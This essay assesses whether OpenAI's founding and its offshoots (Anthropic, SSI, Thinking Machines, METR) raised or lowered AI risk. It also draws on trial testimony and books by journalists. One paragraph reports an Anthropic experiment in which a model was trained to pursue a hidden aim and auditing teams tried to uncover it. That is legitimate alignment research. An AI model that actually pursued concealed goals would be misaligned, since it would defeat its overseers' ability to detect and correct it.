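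Expertise mattered more for Anthropic than for the later labs. In *Is OpenAI OK?*, Gwern credits OpenAI's early success to a small group with good judgment about which ideas to pursue, including Amodei, Kaplan, Christiano and Sutskever. They focused on scale when richer labs did not. Once scaling had worked, he writes, almost anyone with enough money could follow. By 2024 a famous founder's main advantage was being able to raise that money.

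When researchers leave a lab to found another, the total number of researchers stays the same, and the lab they left may slow down. Gwern thought OpenAI would suffer from losing its safety staff because their research had often also made its models more capable. But a new lab raises money that investors would not have given to OpenAI, and it gives every existing lab another competitor to worry about.

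### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Amodei left because he feared that OpenAI did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough, according to Lawfare. The founders expected AI's impact to rival that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and they weren't confident that it would go well, as Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains. It may seem odd that they responded by building it. Their argument has four parts:

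1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one group of worried people builds it.
2. It is therefore better for some of the leading developers to care about safety than for none of them to.
3. Researchers need access to the most advanced models to find out how those models go wrong.
4. A careful company that succeeds commercially can influence laws and make its competitors copy its precautions.

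Anthropic calls the first two parts a "calculated bet". Amodei calls the hoped-for result of the fourth a "race to the top", and he repeated the phrase in his September 2026 call for slower progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. For example, whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on what safeguards the developer adds and how well the developer tests them.

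That is a good reason to want careful people building AI, but it doesn't show that an additional company reduces risk. Anthropic joined OpenAI and Google rather than replacing them, so if its arrival made them hurry, its own precautions have to make up for that. In his notes, *Anthropic*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak found the 2023 statement unpersuasive because it did not discuss how Anthropic would affect other labs, or how its founders, funders and employees would resist their enormous incentives to go faster.

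Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's mathematical model of a race can show how much a new lab's effect on risk depends on the other labs' reactions. Suppose two hostile teams of similar ability each settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. A third team then joins and keeps its safety level at 0.9 whatever the others do. Its precautions slow it down so much that it wins only 7% of the time. If the other two don't react, the risk falls to 47%. If they respond to the added competition by cutting their safety level to 0.47, the risk returns to 50%. If they instead follow the newcomer's example and raise it to 0.55, the risk falls to 42%.

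A careful lab that trails the others therefore affects risk mainly by influencing them. Its own caution matters much more once it leads, as Anthropic now does by some measures.

### How careful has Anthropic been?

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in the summer of 2022 is good evidence that the people who run a lab can make a difference, because it meant giving up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. But the release of ChatGPT soon removed most of the reason for waiting. Some early investors and employees believed, after talking with the company's leaders, that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. The company made no formal promise to stay behind, and in March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4.

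In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, a scale borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse than the one below. Anthropic committed to pausing if a model reached a level before the protections were ready.

The policy changed how Anthropic released its models. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, so it applied the policy's third-level safeguards, including filters that block such conversations. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

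Matuschak's worry about incentives looks justified. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. The new policy relies more on public risk reports and on goals the company sets for itself. Under it, Anthropic would delay development if it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Its leaders decide whether both conditions hold, much as OpenAI's leaders decide whether the Charter's promise to stop competing applies. Two months after Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.2.

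Anthropic's safety research is easier to defend. Chris Olah continued the interpretability work he had led at OpenAI. In 2023 his team used a sparse autoencoder to separate the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, most of which people could interpret. The next year the team extracted millions of features from a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One became active in response to text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When the researchers strengthened that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer, which showed that the feature influenced what the model wrote.

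In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using interpretability and a search of the training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. This supports the claim that researchers need close access to models, although finding an aim that colleagues planted is probably easier than finding one that nobody intended.

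Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for these methods. An outside group published similar work using sparse autoencoders on language models a few weeks before Olah's team did in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied the technique to much larger models in 2024. Without Anthropic, the research would have continued, though probably more slowly and with fewer people.

Anthropic has also lobbied for regulation that its competitors opposed. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. Anthropic has since backed several state laws that require companies to publish their safety practices. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that such transparency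 is no longer enough, and that Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. A small research institute could hardly have had this influence, but so far it has produced disclosure rules and no rules that would slow the race.

### The charge that Anthropic added a strong racer

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list on the stock market. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81 billion, more than any company before it. The shares closed at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Karpf noted that before the sale, Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

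The weekly newsletter *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 tied with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's index that month and led it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index. With a model at this level, Anthropic can't fairly describe itself as a cautious follower.

Anthropic also seems to have sped up the race. OpenAI reportedly hurried ChatGPT's launch because of a false rumour about Anthropic's plans, and Anthropic's models have repeatedly taken the lead from OpenAI's since 2024. Its success gives investors another reason to pay for larger models. Most of the money it raised in November will presumably go towards computing power, and shareholders who bought at $83 will want growth. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors are allowed to put its mission ahead of profit, but doing so is much harder now than when a few worried donors owned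 much of the company.

Another frontier lab also gives thieves another target. In June 2026 Anthropic restricted its two most capable models worldwide after the US government imposed export controls on them. According to the Washington Examiner, officials were concerned about reports that suspected Chinese hackers had gained access to one of the models, Mythos. The government lifted the controls after a review. Anthropic had been unusually careful about who could use an earlier version of Mythos, but choosing customers carefully evidently didn't remove the danger.

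Whether Anthropic has raised or lowered risk depends mostly on how fast OpenAI and Google would have gone without it. They were already competing hard by 2023 and had plenty of money, so Anthropic probably didn't start the race, but it did make it closer. Someone who expects careful testing, interpretability and regulation to be enough can reasonably judge that Anthropic's contributions outweigh the added competition, but they don't for someone who thinks only extra years of research would help.

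### Did Safe Superintelligence avoid commercial pressure?

Sutskever chose a very different design for Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company he co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. SSI promised to have "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. It would sell nothing until it had built one, so that product deadlines and the need for quick profits wouldn't distract it. It also said it would "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Hassabis had once imagined a similar elite group working in seclusion, but when SSI began, several larger companies were already far along in developing advanced AI.

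Hetzner (2024) noted at the time that SSI's founders hadn't explained how they would pay their bills or earn a return for investors. They have depended on investors ever since. According to i-SCOOP, Meta tried and failed to buy the company in 2025. It also reports that Daniel Gross, one of the three founders, then left to join Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive. Turning down Meta is decent evidence that Sutskever meant what he had said about independence.

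He has become less committed to the rest of the plan. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something before superintelligence, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. OpenAI makes a similar argument for iterative deployment.

In July 2026 Nvidia made a "substantial" investment in SSI, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported SSI's announcement that its research was now "worth scaling". Neither company disclosed the amount. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put it at about $5 billion and reported that SSI had raised $7 billion while hiring just over 50 people, or up to $140 million per hire. Some investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever to move towards a product. One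 of them announced in August that SSI would launch its first model within days, but SSI had not publicly launched one by early December.

SSI has sold nothing in more than two years, and in that sense it has kept its promise. But it still needs enormous amounts of money, and that need is what changed OpenAI. Outsiders also cannot check whether SSI's safety work is ahead of its capabilities, because it publishes almost nothing about either.

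According to Globes, experts speculated that SSI's model would keep learning after release by changing its own weights as it reads. If they are right, testing the model before release would reveal less about how it behaves later, and SSI would need a way to keep it safe as it changes.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and briefly its interim chief executive when the board dismissed Altman. Her new company, Thinking Machines Lab, has a mission to build AI that "extends human will and judgment" (*Inkling*, 2026), and she didn't present it mainly as a safety project. In July 2026, the lab introduced its first open-weight model, Inkling, which businesses can download and adapt to their own work. The model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time. The lab admits that Inkling is not the best model available, according to Constantin's *Thinking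 Machines Inkling* (2026).

This is closer to OpenAI's original openness than anything OpenAI now does at the frontier. Inkling probably changed the risk of misuse very little, because stronger open models already existed. Two of the lab's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, also took their expertise back to OpenAI in January 2026.

Reflecting on Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in her first public appearance for 18 months, Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks, according to Dina (2026) in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*.

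### Former staff who went into oversight

Some people left OpenAI to monitor AI companies rather than start new ones. Paul Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center in 2021. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, built a team there to test models for dangerous abilities, and the team became the independent organisation METR in 2023.

METR is best known for measuring how long a task AI can handle. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 they reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, models would go from handling one-hour tasks to handling eight-hour tasks in 21 months. Governments and companies can plan around a trend like this much more easily than around a general warning. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged METR's November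 2026 report on how AI is speeding up AI research to be one of the week's three big stories.

Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. In a November 2026 interview, he warned that AI could outperform human AI researchers within a year if current trends continue. In Britain, Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language, became chief scientist of the government's AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer.

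When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI stopped enforcing such agreements the next month, after they became public. Gwern pointed out that as of July 2025 the company could still prevent former employees from selling their shares, which would give them a reason to stay quiet. Kokotajlo went on to lead the group that wrote *AI 2027*, which US Vice President JD Vance said he had read.

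Miles Brundage founded an institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits of AI companies. He wants auditors to examine how a whole company manages risk, including its security and its internal use of AI, because testing a finished model can't reveal those things.

These people have probably reduced risk. Their work adds little to AI's capabilities, and it has given the public and governments information that the labs had reasons to withhold. But they can't force a company to act on what they find, and METR needs the labs' permission to test unreleased models.

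OpenAI deserves modest credit for what Christiano and Barnes did after leaving. Working there gave them technical knowledge and made officials take them seriously. But Christiano was writing about AI safety before OpenAI existed, and Barnes had worked at DeepMind. Without OpenAI, they might well have ended up criticizing Google and testing its models instead.

### How much belongs to OpenAI's founding?

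Anthropic's founders would still have cared about AI safety without OpenAI. Amodei was a senior researcher at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI (The Singju Post, 2025), and Olah worked there too. In 2016 they wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential list of research questions, with Christiano, Schulman and two others. The core of a safety group therefore existed within months of OpenAI's launch, partly inside Google.

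They would have lacked the experience of building GPT-3, the reputation it gave them and a reason to leave together. Google might not have let them spend so much on one language model. They could still have founded a lab eventually, but investors in 2021 would have had much less reason to back it. It seems more likely that most of them would have stayed at Google or gone to DeepMind. They might have made those companies more careful, or simply helped them move faster.

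Counting any good that Anthropic has done in OpenAI's favour can be a mistake, because Anthropic's argument starts from the assumption that powerful AI is coming anyway, and OpenAI helped to make that true. Suppose, as an illustration, that the risk of catastrophe would be 20% with neither company, 26% with OpenAI alone and 24% with both. Anthropic has then lowered the risk by two percentage points, and its founders were right to start it, but founding OpenAI still raised the risk by four points. If the risk with both companies is 29% instead, founding OpenAI raised it by nine points, three of them through Anthropic. If there was a one-in-three chance that the same people would have founded a similar lab without OpenAI, only about two of those three points are attributable to OpenAI.

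Manheim offers two explanations for why OpenAI lost so many people. The economic explanation is that a technology this valuable was never going to stay inside a single nonprofit. The other is that Altman lost the trust of colleagues who cared about the original mission. When Manheim wrote, only two of Altman's ten fellow co-founders were still at the company. Under either explanation, the departures are effects of OpenAI's founding. In 2015 the founders could have predicted that valuable knowledge would spread, though hardly the particular quarrels of 2020 or 2023, because they had just built their own lab by persuading researchers to leave Google for a project that promised to be more trustworthy.

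## How do OpenAI's founders judge it now?

Elon Musk now thinks that founding OpenAI made AI advance faster. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview with The Economist on 23 July, he said he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had "more or less a monopoly on AI" at the time. Anthropic, which he considers the current leader, then split off from OpenAI. He said these events had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention".

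Musk's complaint in 2023 was different. He tweeted that OpenAI had become a secretive, profit-seeking company "effectively controlled by Microsoft", and added, "Not what I intended at all" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He was blaming other people for what they did with the lab after he left, whereas his 2026 remark is about the decision to create it, in which he took part. Even if OpenAI had stayed an open nonprofit, it could have made Google hurry and trained the people who went on to found Anthropic.

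But Musk did not say that founding OpenAI had made the world more dangerous. He had earlier put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. In July he said the risk was "not zero" and that humans would probably not be in control in ten years. Even so, he thought people probably shouldn't press a stop button if one existed, because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. That view gives him less reason to regret speeding AI up, but he has still conceded one of the main charges made by critics who want more time for safety research.

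He also said that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", which fits poorly with his admission, because OpenAI's founding made less difference if AI would have sped up anyway. A person can be sad about the acceleration, he said, "or join the club". This view is convenient for him, since he now runs a competing AI business inside SpaceX.

Three months earlier, Musk had testified that he would have created an open-source nonprofit "with or without" Altman or Brockman, Robertson reported. If so, their decision to join him mattered less, and his own mattered more. But Altman had proposed a lab to Musk in May 2015, and Musk was suing both men over the charity and wanted jurors to see its purpose as his own. A lab without them might also have lacked Sutskever, whom Musk and Brockman each claim credit for recruiting. Brockman told the jury that Sutskever kept wavering about leaving Google, then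 texted him a final yes shortly before the launch.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024. He accused the first three of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly by moving a charity's staff and technology into a company that made its insiders rich. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit company dismantled.

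OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had donated without conditions and had supported a for-profit company as long as he could control it. Altman testified that Musk first asked for 90% of the shares and never accepted less than a majority, according to Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*. When his co-founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman called this "hair-raising", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He also told the jury that the charge of stealing a charity was "difficult to wrap my head around", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

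Musk's conduct since 2018 weakened his claim to be defending a charity. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he testified that nobody who wanted to make money from AI should control it, because it might end up "killing us all". He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. In February 2025, while suing OpenAI, he also led a group of investors that offered $97 billion for control of it. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, testified that an offer by for-profit investors to buy the nonprofit seemed to contradict the spirit of the lawsuit.

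The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, and they found that he had known by 2021 about the conduct he complained of, according to Capital Brief. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its decision and dismissed the case.

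Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He insisted that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves and that the only question was when, The Decoder (2026) reported. There was no public sign of a ruling by early December. Even a victory might decide very little. According to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a University of Western Australia commentary on the case, the court is expected to consider only a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed.

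In March 2027 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear a separate case in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) ("OpenAI and Musk's second courtroom clash this year"). Apple settled in September. The case is about competition, so it won't test whether OpenAI made AI safer either.

### Why the trial did not settle the question of risk

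The jurors answered only questions about the time limit, so they never reached Musk's main accusations. Even a full verdict would not have shown whether OpenAI raised or lowered AI risk, because Musk's claims concerned promises about money and control. Whether or not OpenAI kept those promises, it could have started a dangerous race or produced research that one day prevents a disaster.

The judge also kept most discussion of AI's dangers out of the trial. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers before the jury came in, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). She also pointed out that Musk, despite his warnings, was building a company in the same field. Musk still told the jury that he had "extreme concerns" about AI and that it might be as smart as any human by 2027.

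The fullest testimony about risk came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a long-standing advocate of stricter oversight of AI. Musk's lawyers called him as an expert witness, at $5,000 an hour. He described a "winner-take-all" race, which works roughly like this:

1. The first company to build AGI would have a very big advantage, and its lead would keep growing.
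2. A handful of early companies could therefore come to control most of the world's economic activity.
3. With so much to gain, each company feels it has to stay in the race, and safety may become "a secondary consideration".
4. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, so a company that hurries is taking a risk it can't measure.

According to PC Gamer, Russell also testified that a figure at Google DeepMind had described being in a race the company couldn't pull out of. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with Hassabis's public statements about commercial pressure.

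Russell's fee is a reason for caution, though probably not the most important one. In March 2023, well before Musk sued, Russell had already put his name to a public appeal for labs to stop training more powerful models for six months, so he didn't adopt these views for money. But Musk's lawyers chose him because his views suited their case. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) noted that his job was to describe the general pressure around AGI, not to assess OpenAI's internal safety policies. Local News Matters reported that, under cross-examination, he accepted that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI.

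Russell's argument can also support the founders. If the first company to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage, then leaving Google without a serious competitor in 2015 was dangerous, and creating one was a reasonable response. Russell explained why the race is dangerous, but blaming OpenAI for it also requires believing that, without OpenAI, other companies would have stayed out or moved more slowly.

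### Altman's defence

Altman judged OpenAI's record in his essay "Ten years", published on 11 December 2025, the tenth anniversary of the company's announcement. He wrote that OpenAI "pioneered technical work for making AI safe and robust in a practical way" and still works in that spirit. He thought that the world had done a good job so far of limiting AI's harms and that OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within ten more years. He accepted most of the blame for the company's wrong decisions but didn't identify them.

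The essay, published by OpenAI, never mentions Google, Anthropic or a race, so Altman doesn't answer the charge that Musk has since partly admitted. His observation about harm is also little comfort to people who fear a loss of control, because they expect the worst harm to come from AI more powerful than anything available in 2025.

Altman testified in court that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He and Brockman had raised about $50 million from charitable donors, but they needed hundreds of millions and eventually billions. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion from donors. Altman replied, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit," referring to the value of the nonprofit's stake in the company.

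Altman is probably right about the money. Microsoft alone invested $13 billion, more than four times the $3 billion figure Molo gave for Stanford. A charity with $3 billion could easily have paid for GPT-3, whose final training run cost roughly $12 million, but it would have fallen behind soon afterwards.

However, the argument assumes that OpenAI had to compete with the richest companies in the world. A charity with $50 million could have paid for a lot of safety research and tested other companies' models. Altman would say that such a group would have had no influence over how AGI was built. His critics think that staying small would have been safer, and that the billions allowed OpenAI to speed everyone up.

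When his own lawyer asked him to look back on OpenAI, Altman said that if he had known how difficult and painful it would be, he "would never have tried". He added that it had been awesome and he was extremely grateful he had done it. His regret was about the strain on himself, and he did not suggest that the world would have been safer without OpenAI.

### What Brockman and Sutskever said under oath

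Brockman, who is still OpenAI's president, testified that the mission had always been his first goal and that Musk was the one who wanted sole control. He said being a nonprofit had given OpenAI the "moral high ground" over competitors such as Google DeepMind, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He considers OpenAI an extraordinary success because the nonprofit now owns shares worth as much as $200 billion and can spend its wealth on health research and protecting society from AI's effects.

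That money could do a lot of good. But the shares are valuable because investors expect OpenAI to build very powerful AI and sell it widely, so the charity gets richer as the technology it is supposed to make safe becomes more advanced. If OpenAI raised the chance of a catastrophe, the charity's money would do little to make up for it.

Brockman's own stake in OpenAI is worth up to $30 billion. Musk's lawyers read the jury parts of Brockman's private journal from 2017, in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that if the founders went ahead with a for-profit company without Musk, Musk could "correctly" say that they had not been honest with him. The journal is better evidence of Brockman's motives than his testimony, because he didn't write it for a courtroom. It doesn't prove that he was insincere about the mission, because people can want both to do good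 and to get rich.

Sutskever's testimony on 11 May helped both sides. He said he had spent about a year collecting proof that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The resulting document ran to 52 pages. He said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. He also called his Superalignment team's work the most important at the company in the long term.

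But Sutskever supported Altman's account of OpenAI's finances. He said OpenAI had raised a reasonable amount from donors, but a computer on the scale of the human brain would cost "a lot of dollars", and the founders had agreed that this required a for-profit company. When the judge asked what more computing power had done for OpenAI, he compared it to "the difference between an ant and a cat", WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported.

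Sutskever seems to regret how Altman ran OpenAI, not that they founded it. He told the court that he had put his life into the lab and "didn't want it to be destroyed". In an earlier deposition, in October 2025, he said he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, according to Calcalist. That company, Safe Superintelligence, competes with OpenAI, so he could gain from criticising Altman. But he also owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares at the time of the trial, so he could lose from damaging OpenAI. He is probably the most reliable of the four because he had interests on both sides.

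### How much weight the founders' judgments deserve

The founders are the best source on what they intended, especially where they agree despite their quarrels. Musk and Altman both say they wanted to develop AGI safely and keep it out of any one person's control, though each accuses the other of trying to take that control. Altman testified that all the co-founders shared this aim (Ruwitch 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). The emails from 2015 to 2018 also support this account, and they are better evidence than anything the founders said in 2026, when billions of dollars and their reputations were at stake.

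Altman's assurances about safety need more checking than the others' because several former colleagues have accused him, under oath, of dishonesty. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati, his former chief technology officer, testified that he once told her OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model could skip review by an internal safety board. She testified that he was not telling the truth. Altman denies being dishonest. He has no direct shares in OpenAI, only an indirect interest through Y Combinator, but he runs the company and his legacy depends on it.

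Musk's admission that OpenAI accelerated AI deserves somewhat more weight than a rival's accusation would, because he shares the responsibility. But he didn't estimate how large the effect was, and he has no special knowledge of what Google would have done without a challenger. People inside Google and DeepMind are better placed to judge that.

The founders were also poor at predicting what OpenAI would become. Quartz (2026) reported that Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering against DeepMind without a complete overhaul, in an email that Altman said was "burned into my memory". OpenAI created its for-profit company three months later and published GPT-3 the following year. Musk knew the lab, its staff and its finances well and still badly misjudged its future, so his opinion about what would have happened without OpenAI deserves no more confidence than that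 forecast did.

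## What do journalists and historians conclude?

Journalists have interviewed hundreds of people besides the founders about OpenAI's history. The main books based on these interviews are Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Each explains why the founders acted and gives some idea of whether events could have gone differently, but none measures OpenAI's effect on AI risk.

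The authors had very different access to the people involved. Metz drew on 400 interviews he did over eight years for *Wired* and *The New York Times*, plus 100 for the book, according to Calum Chace's *Review of Genius Makers by Cade Metz*. Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, interviewed former staff of both OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them unnamed. Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, had Altman's cooperation and did more than 250 interviews, according to InCom-UAB's *The Optimist*. Mallaby talked to Hassabis for over thirty hours, and to rivals and critics such as Sutskever and Suleyman, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where he is a senior fellow.

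Hao had the least help from OpenAI. The company refused to speak to her for three years after she wrote its first major profile, and later withdrew an invitation to interview staff at its headquarters, according to *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025). She still interviewed more than 90 current and former executives and employees, and used internal memos and messages.

| Book | Main subject | Why the founders created OpenAI | Verdict |
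|---|---|---|---|
| *Genius Makers* | The researchers behind deep learning | To offset the power of the big internet companies | Implied: OpenAI joined a corporate arms race |
| *Supremacy* | Altman and Hassabis | To keep Google from controlling AGI | Idealists gave way to big technology companies, perhaps unavoidably |
| *Empire of AI* | OpenAI and the people its growth has harmed | A possibly sincere ideal, defined against Google | OpenAI chose a harmful path and led the industry down it |
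| *The Optimist* | Altman | Musk feared AI, and Altman turned that fear into funding | Implied: Altman gradually made a shared project his own |
| *The Infinity Machine* | Hassabis and DeepMind | To be safer than DeepMind | A race was probably inevitable |

Hagey's *The Optimist* shifts attention from Musk to Altman. The law professor Tim Wu, in a review quoted on W. W. Norton's page for the book, thought it showed Altman "leveraging Musk's paranoia into enormous sums of money". The emails partly support this, since Altman proposed the lab and Musk was plainly afraid of Google. But Musk gave only a small part of the funding the founders had announced, and by calling his fear "paranoia", Wu assumes there was nothing to fear.

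Mallaby thinks the founders were competing over safety. He told the podcaster Yascha Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Musk and Altman wanted to be more responsible than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders later wanted to be more responsible than OpenAI. This helps explain how people who were sincerely concerned about safety could keep founding new labs, since each group only had to believe that it would be more careful than the last.

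### Hao's case against scaling

Hao makes the most sweeping criticism. When she began covering OpenAI, she thought its people "were the good guys", according to Penguin Random House's *Empire of AI*. She came to believe that the company had set the whole industry on a costly and unnecessary path of improving AI mainly by making models bigger. People at OpenAI liked to say that they could write the secret of their success, the word "scale", on a grain of rice.

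Tibor Dessewffy's review, *Too early to tell*, explains how, in her account, the choice to build bigger models gradually came to seem like a law of technology. OpenAI's leaders first wanted bigger models because they expected them to lead to AGI. Later they also needed them to beat competitors and satisfy investors. Bigger models required Microsoft's money, which pushed OpenAI towards selling products, and the success of those products led other companies to build big models too.

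Hao argues that OpenAI's mission made its conduct easier to defend. If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, and will benefit all of humanity in the right hands, then any harm done in the effort to build it first can seem acceptable. The mission is also vague enough to justify almost anything. In a passage quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, she traces how its meaning changed from open research in 2015 to free or cheap AI tools in 2024. She allows that the mission "may have begun as a sincere stroke of idealism".

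Much of the book is about people harmed by AI development. Mophat Okinyi, a contractor in Kenya, had to review 15,000 pieces of AI-generated sexual text a month, some of it describing child abuse, so that OpenAI could build filters. He earned less than $13 a day, or about two cents per piece, and became depressed. In Chile and Uruguay, Hao met activists fighting data centres that would use drinking water in places with drought. She compares AI companies to empires, which also seized resources, exploited labour, controlled knowledge and claimed to be civilising the world.

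She wants more small AI models built for particular tasks, such as a speech recognition tool that processes recordings in Māori to help preserve the language.

Hao told Drilled that there is "no scientific basis" for scaling models at all costs. If she means that nobody had evidence it would work, that goes too far, because Baidu and OpenAI had both measured steady gains from scale before GPT-3. But she is right that scaling was a choice. Scaling laws only predict how much models will improve with more computing power, and companies can decide whether to pursue that improvement.

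It is harder to say which of the harms OpenAI caused. Dessewffy argues that conditions like Okinyi's come mainly from older inequalities in the world economy, which AI companies exploit and sometimes make worse. Okinyi's employer, Sama, had been a leading supplier of content moderation to Facebook, so without OpenAI its workers might have been reading equally disturbing posts for another client. The environmental harms are easier to connect with OpenAI, because ChatGPT contributed to the surge in spending on data centres.

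Tom Johnson, the technical writer behind I'd Rather Be Writing, found Hao's alternative unconvincing because OpenAI had also started with altruistic aims, then discovered that it needed enormous amounts of money, computing power and data. Hao could reply that a Māori transcription project avoids those needs because it isn't trying to build AGI. That is a good answer for the people running such a project, but their work wouldn't stop other companies from pursuing AGI.

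### Why her verdict differs from Yudkowsky's

Hao and Yudkowsky both think OpenAI has done great harm, but Yudkowsky's judgment is about humans losing control of AI. A lab that paid its data workers well, used little water and shared its profits with the public would meet many of Hao's demands. If that lab built a superintelligence nobody could control, Yudkowsky would still expect the superintelligence to kill everyone. He might well prefer a secretive lab that treated its workers badly but spent decades learning to control AI before building anything dangerous, though Hao would consider that lab another empire.

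Hao's reporting is relevant to one kind of AI risk, the concentration of power. It is good evidence that OpenAI became the kind of powerful company its founders had feared. The harm to workers and water supplies also matters, but we can learn little from it about the chance of a catastrophe.

Hao's argument about scaling can also support critics who worry about extinction, though she doesn't use it that way. If the industry didn't have to scale up, OpenAI's decision to do so probably sped up the arrival of powerful AI more than it would have if everyone had already been heading that way. Dessewffy and Johnson both complain that she treats AGI mostly as a story companies tell, without assessing whether they could build it. Deck approves of her focus and thinks the most pressing dangers are the ones already here. But deciding whether present harms matter more than a future catastrophe requires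 some estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

### Was the race inevitable?

Mallaby is inclined to think somebody would have started a race anyway. When Mounk asked why people build a technology they fear, he answered that everyone is excited and scared by technology but goes ahead regardless, and that otherwise "humans would still be living in caves". He doesn't think this makes disaster inevitable. He wants governments to restrict powerful open-weight models, test new models before release and perhaps make labs set aside a fifth of the cost of large training runs for safety research.

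Peter McCluskey, who reviewed *The Infinity Machine* on LessWrong, doubts the book's claim that rivalry between the United States and China made it "almost impossible" to stop the race among American companies. He is unsure whether this is Mallaby's own view or Hassabis's. He says much of the book's evidence suggests that Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to China. He also points to nuclear treaties as proof that countries more hostile to each other than these two can cooperate.

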